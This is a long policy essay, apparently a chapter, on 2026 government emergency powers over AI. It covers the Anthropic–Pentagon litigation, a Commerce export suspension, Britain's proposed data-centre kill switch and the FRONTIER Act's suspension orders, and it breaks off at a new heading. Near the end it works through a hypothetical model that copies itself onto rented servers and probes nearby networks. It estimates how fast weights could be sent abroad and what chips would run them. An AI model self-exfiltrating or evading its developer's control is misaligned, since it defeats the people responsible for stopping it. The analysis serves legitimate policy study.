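In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, and the evidence was unusually direct. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael's memorandum listed the company's public statements among the reasons to distrust it. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet, and Lin thought it had not proved this. The two limits had been in force for two years without causing alarm, and on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new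 contract, saying "we are very close here".

Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process, because a domestic company is entitled to notice and a chance to reply before officials brand it a security risk, unless the matter is urgent. She found no urgency and thought a reply would have corrected a basic mistake. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that the military tests each new version before installing it. In court the government stopped defending the claim about wartime sabotage and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future model. Many software suppliers could do that, so Anthropic differed from them only in having lost officials' trust.

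The 2011 law was another obstacle for the Pentagon. Lin read it as a law about covert sabotage by an adversary, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The law also requires the secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees that did not discuss any such measures. The government's lawyers also conceded that no statute authorised the order for military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

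Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, so her ruling protects Anthropic from punishment but does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

### The appeal in Washington

The appeals court read the 2018 law much more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk the statute covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that quotes the opinion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court considered balancing the risks of a new technology to be the secretary's job and found that he had not exceeded his authority under the statute or the Constitution. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

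That definition explains much of the difference between the rulings. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, so the majority did not have to find that Anthropic was an enemy. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that the majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

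The 2018 law also normally requires an agency to notify a company and consider its response before excluding it. But an agency head can postpone those steps for an urgent national security interest, which is in effect a small emergency power. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, describes the panel as approving an immediate blacklisting on such urgent grounds.

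On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of their reading, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk.

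The critics are right that the ruling could apply broadly. Every company that trains a model can influence it, so if influence is enough to exclude a supplier, only an official's judgement separates trusted suppliers from excluded ones. But Congress wrote "any person", and judges cannot narrow a statute just because they dislike its breadth. If the ruling stands, Congress would have to amend the law to narrow it.

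MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government told the appeals court Lin's decision did not affect its case, because the two designations were "distinct agency actions". This argument is good on the statutes, which are worded differently, but weaker on the Constitution, which is the same in both courts. Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case but probably would, because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's decision too (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 statute remains in force, and Anthropic is still excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain despite winning in California.

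### A ban on foreign users that reached everyone

The second action concerned what Anthropic's models could do. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software, and gave selected partners access so that they could repair their systems. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) explains that the same skill would let an attacker freeze payment networks, shut down hospitals or take telephone and internet services offline. Anthropic then released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for the general public, with restrictions on finding security flaws.

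On 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. According to the Brennan Center, another company had apparently warned officials of a loophole in the restrictions that foreign adversaries could exploit.

Anthropic withdrew the models from all its customers because it had no quick way to tell who was a foreign national. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, so a French engineer in Ohio may pose the same legal problem as a customer in Paris. Anthropic could have blocked foreign internet addresses within hours, but that would not have identified foreign nationals inside the United States. Many people also use Claude through other companies' products, and Anthropic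 may never learn their names. The Commerce Department's plan for identity checks on cloud customers might have helped, but it had never taken effect.

Customers got both models back on 1 July, after 19 days. That was short for a use of emergency powers, and only slightly longer than Somin and Braver would allow without a vote in Congress. But the interruption had no fixed deadline, so customers could not have known in June whether it would last three weeks or a year.

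The trigger was also better than many critics of emergency powers would expect, because officials acted on a report of a specific fault in one system, which they could check and the company could repair. But the remedy fitted the problem badly. Officials used an export law, whose natural remedy is to stop exports. Even a perfectly enforced nationality ban would have left the loophole open to a determined attacker, since a foreign intelligence service can recruit an American or steal an American's password. The ban would also have cut off British hospitals trying to secure their own software. An order to close the loophole, or to switch off the risky function for users Anthropic had not vetted, would have dealt with the danger more directly.

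### How voluntary testing became a licence in practice

Earlier in June, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary testing process. Developers may give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it out of concern for innovation. The final order disclaims any licensing requirement.

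Two weeks after the Commerce Department's action, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations vetted by the federal government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from the administration. It warns that such limits could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad. Combs (2026) reported in *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* that the policy change quickly drew opposition.

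Because of these events, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare. No law requires permission to release an AI model, but a developer that skips the tests now knows that the government can take its model off the market afterwards. The Brennan Center likewise expects companies to fear legal and financial consequences if they release a model without the government's approval.

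A withdrawal does much more harm per day than a delayed release, because products that customers have built on the model stop working and some customers will move to a competitor for good. A developer might therefore accept a certain wait of 30 days to avoid a possible withdrawal of 19, even though the wait is longer. It also has to consider what else an annoyed government might do. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic three months earlier would make any general counsel cautious, even though the two disputes involved different departments and allies of the administration deny that they were connected.

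An informal licence can be harder to challenge than a formal one, because a company that "voluntarily" delays a release has no decision to appeal, whereas a company can normally ask a court to review a formal refusal. Export controls are also hard to challenge, because Congress has largely exempted them from the Administrative Procedure Act, one of the laws Lin used to strike down the 2011 designation. On 8 June, four days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) objected that the executive order relied on broad discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and judicial accountability.

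The word "licensing" still overstates how widely the arrangement applies. The visible pressure was on the leading companies, and a startup releasing a less capable model may never hear from the government. The arrangement is therefore narrower than the permits in the Center for AI Policy's first bill, which would have applied to companies by law. This may not reassure smaller developers, though, because nobody outside the process can read the rules to see who is covered.

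### Retaliation, secrecy and missing authority

Civil-liberties groups entered the litigation early, with three kinds of objection. The first is retaliation. In June the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and two other groups filed a joint brief in California, *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which argues that the First Amendment protects Claude's safeguards as well as what Anthropic said about them. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy & Technology had already asked the court in Washington for permission to file a brief supporting the company, in their *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026). The docket there lists one outside brief for the government and more than a dozen for Anthropic, including one from 149 former judges and another from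 employees of OpenAI and Google.

Lin accepted the point about Anthropic's public statements and did not have to decide whether the safeguards are speech. If a company's choice of safeguards is protected expression, a developer that removes them could use the same argument to challenge a law that requires them. Civil libertarians might welcome that result, but many supporters of Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons would not.

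Retaliation is also a problem for people who worry about catastrophic risk. A group of 38 AI employees told Lin that the government's actions threatened to chill professional debate among the people who best understand how these systems could be misused. Wasil and colleagues' plan for AI emergencies depends on such people telling the government what they have seen. Employees are less likely to call a hotline if they think officials will punish their employer for disagreeing.

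Another complaint is secrecy. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive one determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March, ten days after it had sued. In the California case, it also learned the factual basis for the designation only through the lawsuit. The administration reportedly completed its testing framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against authoritarianism, has sued to enforce its request for information about the framework. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release anything.

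Some of this secrecy may be justified. Publishing a test of how well a model attacks computer networks could help a developer train its model to pass, or give an attacker ideas. But Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a developer may share a model with foreign governments, and officials could answer these without revealing the tests.

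The third objection is that officials acted without proper authority from Congress. It succeeded completely against Hegseth's order to military contractors, which had no statutory basis, and against the 2011 designation. It has failed so far against the 2018 one. The June order is harder to challenge this way, because Congress did give the Commerce Department broad power over exports. Critics can argue only that Congress never agreed to the use of that power to decide which AI models Americans may buy. The Brennan Center points out that only Congress can establish and fund an independent authority to test and perhaps license advanced models. A company that wanted a judge to consider the question would also have had to act quickly, since many lawsuits take longer than 19 days to reach a first hearing.

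A new AI law could fix the problem of authority in one sentence and the problem of secrecy by requiring publication. It would do much less to prevent retaliation, because an official who wants to punish a critic can do so under a clear statute or a vague one, and can usually present the decision as a safety measure.

### The government's case

The Pentagon's defenders argue that an army must know its equipment will work. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the brief supporting the government, accepts that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

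In the California case, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Few commanders would want to wait for a software company's approval during an attack. Lawfare's analysis, which considers the designation unlawful, agrees that Claude poses "some concerning vendor reliability issues".

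This is a strong argument for buying from another company, but it does not explain why the Treasury or the housing finance agency should stop using Claude, or why a contractor should lose military work because its accounts department used Claude. The government says that ordinary procurement rules would not have stopped Anthropic from serving as a subcontractor. Lin noted that Michael never raised this concern in his memorandum and that existing rules appear to deal with it.

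The government also argues that judges are poorly equipped to review such decisions. In April, while the country was in an active military conflict, the same three judges of the Washington court declined to suspend the designation. In their order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. Wrongly ruling for Anthropic might have led to deaths, while the harm from an error in the other direction would have been mostly financial. That comparison leaves out the effect on other companies, which also learned what they might lose by refusing the Pentagon.

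The case for the June order is that waiting for Congress would have been reckless if a public model had a loophole that could help a hostile state attack hospitals. The Commerce Department already had a law it could use the same day, and the disruption lasted less than three weeks.

Other government actions make both dangers harder to assess. While the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a threat, the White House was discussing cooperation with it on Mythos, and the National Security Agency had begun using the model, according to news reports Lin cited. Although one part of a government can sensibly use a tool that another part distrusts, Lin thought nobody could genuinely believe that a company might sabotage its own software and also invite it to help secure the nation's networks.

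### Whether defined powers would be safer

The Institute for Law & AI, which studies how law should deal with advanced AI, draws a different lesson than the civil libertarians do, arguing that this kind of improvised action shows why Congress needs to legislate. The institute's Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock propose a broader approach called "Radical Optionality", in which governments would build the capacity to deal with dangerous AI now but avoid heavy regulation until they know what the danger is. Regulating too early could leave a government stuck with the wrong rules, while doing nothing could leave it without good options when it needs them.

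The June order supports the argument about capacity. A government with enough skilled testers could have reproduced the reported loophole, worked out who could exploit it and told Anthropic what to repair. Hiring testers, like holding drills, gives officials no new power. An agency that cannot examine a model can do little except leave it alone or ban it. The executive order gives part of the testing work to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which has lost about a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump.

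The case for new legal powers is less certain. Critics can say that if officials used a procurement law to punish a company for its opinions, they should not have a law that lets them seize model weights. Supporters can answer that the lack of an AI emergency law did not restrain those officials. The administration could choose from at least four statutes, including the Defense Production Act, and used the ones that suited it.

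The two designations provide a rough test of who is right. Both were made against the same company in the same month, and they rested largely on the same memorandum. The 2011 law covers adversaries, and it requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain them to Congress. Lin could check each requirement against the record and found that the Pentagon had not met them. The 2018 law covers any person and lets an official postpone a company's right to reply by declaring urgency, and the designation made under it survived. The comparison is imperfect because different judges decided the cases, and Lin would have ruled for Anthropic on constitutional grounds whatever the statute said. Still, it suggests that specific conditions give courts something to enforce, and that a new power drafted as loosely as the 2018 law would add little protection.

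For AI models, those conditions would have to include protection for speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment safeguards, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. In a 1965 case, the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, submit to prompt review by a judge, and bear the burden of proof. A law modelled on that case would have made the Commerce Department show a judge its evidence about the loophole within days. Anthropic could then have objected, while there was still time to change the remedy, that a ban on foreign nationals was the wrong one.

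Hegseth's order to military contractors, which he posted on social media, had no legal basis. Even so, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and 27 days passed before Lin suspended the order. A detailed AI statute would not have prevented the post, but it might have entitled Anthropic to compensation, as the Center for AI Policy's second bill proposed for innocent parties.

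A new law would also leave the old ones in place unless Congress said otherwise. Anthropic won its case under the 2011 law but remained excluded under the 2018 law, which shows that a well-drafted statute achieves little when a looser one allows the same action. The FRONTIER Act includes a clause that is meant to prevent this and would make the Act's powers exclusive.

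## Shutdown powers proposed in Britain and the United States in 2026

In June and July 2026, legislators in London and Washington drafted emergency powers over AI. The British proposal would let a minister shut down data centres. Section 8 of the American FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a particular model. The act's sponsor is Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act.

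### Sobel's amendment

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the rules for protecting the computer networks behind essential services such as power and healthcare. In *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, the Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026) proposed adding clause NC12 to the bill. The clause would allow regulations that let the Secretary of State order data centres, or AI systems running in them, to be shut down during an "AI security or operational emergency". Eleven other MPs signed it, mostly Labour but including two Conservatives.

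The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that a network covered by the law had been compromised, that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if it is reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

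This trigger is in one respect tighter than critics of emergency powers might expect, because something must already have gone wrong with a particular network. That rules out a minister acting on a forecast about AI in general, which was Frazier's worry. But the clause sets no numerical threshold for "large-scale". It also covers compromises people cause by "non-autonomous means", so a criminal gang that used a chatbot to help attack several hospitals might qualify.

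The trigger also does not cover a case its supporters care about, a model that gets out of a laboratory before its release. An AI system counts as "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to the operators of essential services, so such a model would not count, however much damage it did.

The campaign group ControlAI, which worked with Sobel on the text, stresses in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that the amendment defines superintelligence, possibly for the first time in any law. The word "superintelligent" appears only near the end of the clause, in a duty to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of an emergency. Those causes must include systems that can compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upset international stability, "including systems described as" superintelligent. This is closer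 to an example than a definition. Sobel told *The Telegraph* that a superintelligent system could do as much harm as a nuclear strike, but the reference to superintelligence has no effect on when a minister may act under NC12.

The clause would also require data centre operators to install whatever equipment a shutdown needs, keep a secure line to the minister, and hold regular exercises to check that they could receive and carry out an order. An exercise might show, before any emergency, that a building also hosts a hospital's records. However, a hostile state that got into the secure line could use it to close British data centres. In the June debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the chair of Parliament's joint committee on national security strategy said that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches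 in hundreds of buses imported from China.

NC12 is more thorough in its preparations than in its safeguards. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate, but neither House would have to approve the order, which would have no expiry date. A data centre would have to stay closed until there had been an investigation and steps had been taken to prevent a recurrence.

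Under the clause, an operator could ask the High Court to cancel requirements or award compensation only when officials use separate enforcement powers, such as closing premises themselves, because they think the operator is breaking the regulations or is about to. An operator that obeyed the minister's original order would have no such right, so it would be less protected than one suspected of disobedience. The operator that obeyed could still ask for ordinary judicial review, in which English judges check whether a minister acted lawfully and rationally, but they seldom award damages.

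### The Lords version and the government's own powers

The Commons never voted on NC12. On 16 June MPs rejected three other amendments, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, and then passed the bill without a division. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), the official record of the bill's stages, shows that a Lords committee began examining it on 1 September.

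In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers over AI systems and data centres. *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that ControlAI supports both versions. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* quotes Clement-Jones calling the powers a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it reached critical infrastructure.

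Clement-Jones does not generally favour giving ministers wide discretion. In the same committee he tried to remove two provisions that would let them amend the Act by regulation, and proposed public consultation before they issued many of the bill's other rules. He also wanted to give the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, powers of inspection and enforcement, which would help ensure that a minister considering a shutdown had reliable evidence about the model.

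The British government rejected the shutdown proposal. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking a model there would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that the proposal remained before Parliament but was unlikely to become law without government support.

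Ministers were meanwhile seeking a different power that might have some of the same effects. Government amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let the Secretary of State order an organisation that provides essential services to stop using, remove or disable products from a supplier anywhere in the world. The minister would only have to consider that a national security risk "could arise" from the product, and that the order was necessary and proportionate.

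Civil libertarians have more reason to worry about the government's version than about NC12. A minister could withhold the reasons for an order on national security grounds, skip consulting the supplier, and forbid the recipient to reveal that the order existed. NC12 would at least require a public emergency and a report to Parliament. But the government's version requires proportionality, while NC12 has no explicit proportionality requirement, and officials could tell a hospital to stop using one AI product without closing the building that hosts it.

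The government added to its plans with an amendment tabled on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Detailed rules would follow after consultation. A few days later, in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) objected that a new government clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products, wherever the companies were based. Testing is a milder power than shutdown, and the Institute for Law & AI would probably welcome it, but critics of the 2024 model bill made the same objection to broad discretion.

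### The FRONTIER Act's size thresholds

Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. The office of Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a summary. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have all the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious safety incidents |
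| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Retain a government-licensed outside verifier with continuing access to records |

This arrangement largely answers the complaint that safety rules protect large companies, since the duties with the highest fixed costs apply only to the largest developers. Emergency orders, however, can be issued to developers in every tier. A startup with no revenue could receive one after a single training run above the threshold. That makes sense if the aim is to stop a dangerous model, because the danger does not depend on the developer's sales.

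Commerce Department officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, whereas the 2024 model bill made it hard to loosen rules. This restriction would prevent officials from gradually extending the law to models trained with less compute. But as training became more efficient, equally dangerous models could fall below the thresholds, and emergency orders could not apply to them unless Congress amended the Act.

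### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the bill, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

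These numbers are much more precise than the British wording, but the definition of "imminent" is looser. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the catastrophe itself need not be close. A model that might help someone build a weapon in three years arguably poses a present risk today. This is the shift from threats to risks that Hobson and Corry warned about. Judges might insist on something closer to the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but Congress could settle the question by requiring the harm itself to be close.

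An order would normally go through two stages. The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary view of the evidence. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue another against the same activity unless the facts had materially changed.

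A final order would last 90 days and would require a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. If the Secretary had already published methods for assessing such risks, officials would have to apply them to the model and include the results. But section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, so the department could avoid this check by never publishing them.

The Secretary could renew a final order any number of times, for 90 days at a time, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. Presidents renew national emergencies in much the same way, and the Act would leave renewal to the same official who issued the order. But it would also let a court review each renewal, and it would require the order to be lifted early once the developer had met the order's stated conditions or the danger had passed. The Secretary would have 14 days to answer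 a developer's request to lift the order early.

Congress would receive a copy of every order, including any technical assessment, within three days, and a general report twice a year. The department would publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, so ignoring a provisional order for its full 45 days could cost up to $450 million. Wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

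### A weak point in the court review

A developer would have ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary would have 30 days after that to decide. The hearing officer may be someone the Secretary appoints. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it, though the bill does not define "adequate". The 2024 model bill, by contrast, would have required a developer challenging certain rules to prove that removing them was safe.

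Under the bill's text, courts could not normally review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office mentions "exclusive judicial review" by the federal court in Washington but omits this restriction. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days and never issued a final one, a judge might never consider whether it was lawful. The June order against Anthropic lasted 19 days, so a similar order under this Act could end before any court could review it.

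The bill makes a narrow exception for constitutional claims, preserving only a claim that "this section", or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. In California, Anthropic successfully argued that officials had used a law to punish its speech. A company making that argument under the bill would be challenging the motive for one order, not the Act itself, so on a literal reading it would have to wait. American courts are reluctant to read a statute as closing off constitutional claims, and a judge might read the exception more broadly. Congress could remove the doubt by adding the words "or an order issued under it".

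After a final order, the Washington court would have to set a schedule within ten days of a lawsuit. The court could set aside an arbitrary or unlawful order, but the order would stay in force in the meantime unless the judge suspended it. Forty-five days is more than three times the longest period Somin and Braver would allow a president without new legislation, and during that time the only hearing would be before the department that issued the order. Letting a judge review provisional orders within a week would answer most of this objection. The government could still act first, because the order could stay in force while the judge read the evidence.

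### Closing off other routes

The Act's most unusual safeguard is its exclusivity clause, which would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a developer's work on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An action that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The president could not avoid the time limits by using IEEPA or the laws that grant powers over communications networks, unless a provision in one of those laws expressly referred to section 8.

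However, whether the clause applies depends on the reason an official gives. It covers actions taken "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not have prevented the Pentagon from excluding Anthropic, because the stated reason was that the company was an unreliable supplier. The June order is a harder case. A loophole that helps a foreign state attack hospitals might well meet the definition, but officials could describe the same facts as an ordinary export problem. A better clause would cover any order that takes a frontier model off the market for security reasons, however officials describe the danger.

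### The two texts side by side

| | NC12 (Britain) | FRONTIER Act, section 8 (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI contributed to a network compromise posing a catastrophic risk | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary determination for a provisional order |
| Decision-maker | Secretary of State | Secretary of Commerce |
| Scope | Whole data centres, or AI systems in them | Named models, in whole or in part, and versions derived from them |
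| Duration | No limit | 45 days, then 90 days at a time, renewable |
| Review | Report to Parliament within seven days; special High Court route only for enforcement action | Hearing within the department; court review after a final order; notice to Congress within three days |
| Compensation | The High Court may order it after enforcement action | None |
| Effect on others in the same data centre | They may lose service if the minister closes the building | Little direct effect, because the order applies to a model |

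The American FRONTIER Act is better on almost every safeguard that civil libertarians ask for, and it gives judges many more specific conditions to enforce. NC12's advantages are that it can be used only after a compromise has happened and that it makes operators practise. Compensation is poor in both. A developer whose suspended model turned out to be harmless could claim nothing under the FRONTIER Act, but could have claimed under the Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill.

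### A suspected escape beside a hospital's records

Suppose a company offers the public a popular AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its engineers find signs that an unauthorised copy is running on rented servers and probing nearby networks. The same data centre hosts the records of a group of hospitals. Nobody yet knows whether the model copied itself, a thief stole it or an employee made a mistake. It is plausible that the model copied itself, since ITPro reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all admitted that AI agents escaped test environments and breached other companies.

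Under NC12 in Britain, the minister would first need grounds to believe that a covered network had been compromised. Unauthorised use of a cloud company's servers would probably be enough. The model counts as deployed because it is on public sale. A catastrophic risk would be harder to show, since a few suspicious connections are not large-scale disruption. The minister would have a good case if the copy had begun to break into the hospitals' systems.

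The minister could then order the operator to shut down either the AI system or the whole building, and NC12 does not require the narrower choice. Closing the building would stop the copy running there even if nobody could tell which servers it was on, but doctors would lose access to their patients' records. The shutdown could therefore cause the disruption to an essential service that it was meant to prevent. The hospitals would have no right to notice or compensation under the clause, and they could not get back online in that building until the operator had finished its investigation.

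In the United States, the Secretary could issue a provisional order that evening without notice, with a written explanation of why there was no time to give it. The order would name the model and could be limited to particular uses or channels of access. The hospitals' records would stay online. If the company asked for a hearing the next day, the Secretary would have to decide within a month. The company could probably go to court about six weeks after the first order at the latest, if the Secretary had issued a final order by then.

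But the order might not reach the escaped copy. Section 8 lets the Secretary suspend "a frontier developer's" development, deployment or use of a model, and binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. That works if the copy is running in the company's own cloud account, but not if it is running in a stranger's, because neither the stranger nor the cloud company is acting in concert with the developer. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, but the remedy relies on the developer still controlling it.

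Most cloud companies would probably switch off the account as soon as somebody warned them, without a legal order. The gap in the law matters when the host is slow, cannot be reached or does not believe the warning. Congress could fill it by letting the Secretary order any company that has been notified to stop running the named model, and nothing else, on its machines. Britain could get a similar result by allowing the closure of a whole data centre only when the operator could not isolate the AI system, and by requiring the minister to protect essential services first.

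### Whether a shutdown would work

Even a perfectly drafted order may be hard to carry out. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that there is no single off switch. Companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful systems run across many computers, and researchers do not know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. The trade publication A-Team Insight adds that a national order may reach only one part of a service whose backups and controls are in other countries. Unless officials know which services depend on which, they may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system on and switching off many services that the original incident did not involve.

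Copying is the more basic problem. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, and a connection of ten gigabits per second could send it abroad in about 27 minutes. A shutdown order that took officials a day to write would come too late to stop the transfer.

Running the copy is harder than sending it. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 25 of them just to hold this model, or about seven if the weights are compressed to a quarter of their size. An escaped model or a thief would need a small cluster of these expensive chips, most of which belong to companies that know who is renting them. Warning those companies quickly could therefore matter more than shutting down the original site.

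A shutdown helps most when somebody can use the extra time. A few days might let hospitals repair the flaw that a model had been exploiting, much as Anthropic's partners repaired flaws when they received Mythos before its release. The delay helps much less if other developers will soon have the same dangerous ability. Open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, so suspending a single American model would postpone the spread of that ability by months at best.

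Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects superintelligent AI soon, thinks a British shutdown power would do little to protect anyone. He told the BBC that the country would still be "steamrolled" by systems built in the United States. His objection is a strong reply to Sobel's comparison with a nuclear strike, and to any suggestion that Britain could stop superintelligence by closing buildings near London. It has little bearing on a fault in a model running in one of those buildings, which is the emergency that NC12's trigger describes. It also supports giving the power to a government with jurisdiction over the leading developers, as the FRONTIER Act would.

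The Cabinet Office's reply has the same limit. Misuse of a model abroad is no reason to leave it running with access to a British hospital's records. But many AI services that British organisations use run in other countries, and closing domestic data centres would not affect those. The government's proposed orders to essential services might, because a hospital can disconnect from an American model wherever its servers are.

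Some British supporters of a shutdown power worry more about American officials than about rogue AI. Sobel argued for the amendment in a post titled "Britain is not sovereign without an AI kill switch". In the Commons debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science and technology committee, cited the June withdrawal of Fable 5 from foreign nationals as proof that a foreign government's decision could disrupt British plans. Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, which sells a domestic alternative to foreign suppliers, welcomed the Lords proposal but told ITPro that dependence on those suppliers already gives other countries "an effective kill switch" over British infrastructure. However, a British shutdown power would not restore a service that the American government had withdrawn.

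Sobel told the Commons that the government can regulate data centres because they are in Britain. A shutdown power with no time limit and little compensation would give operators a reason to build new ones abroad. British customers could still use the same models over the internet, but the minister would be able to shut down fewer of the data centres running them.

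## The call to declare AI a national emergency and the dispute over evidence

On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, told the US Senate that "AI is a national emergency". He wanted Congress to pass the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had introduced in September. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would need a finding about a particular model before they could suspend it. Sanders and Casar's bill would instead stop the most advanced AI development nationwide because of what it might lead to, so the case for their bill depends much more on general evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe.

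### A declaration with no legal effect

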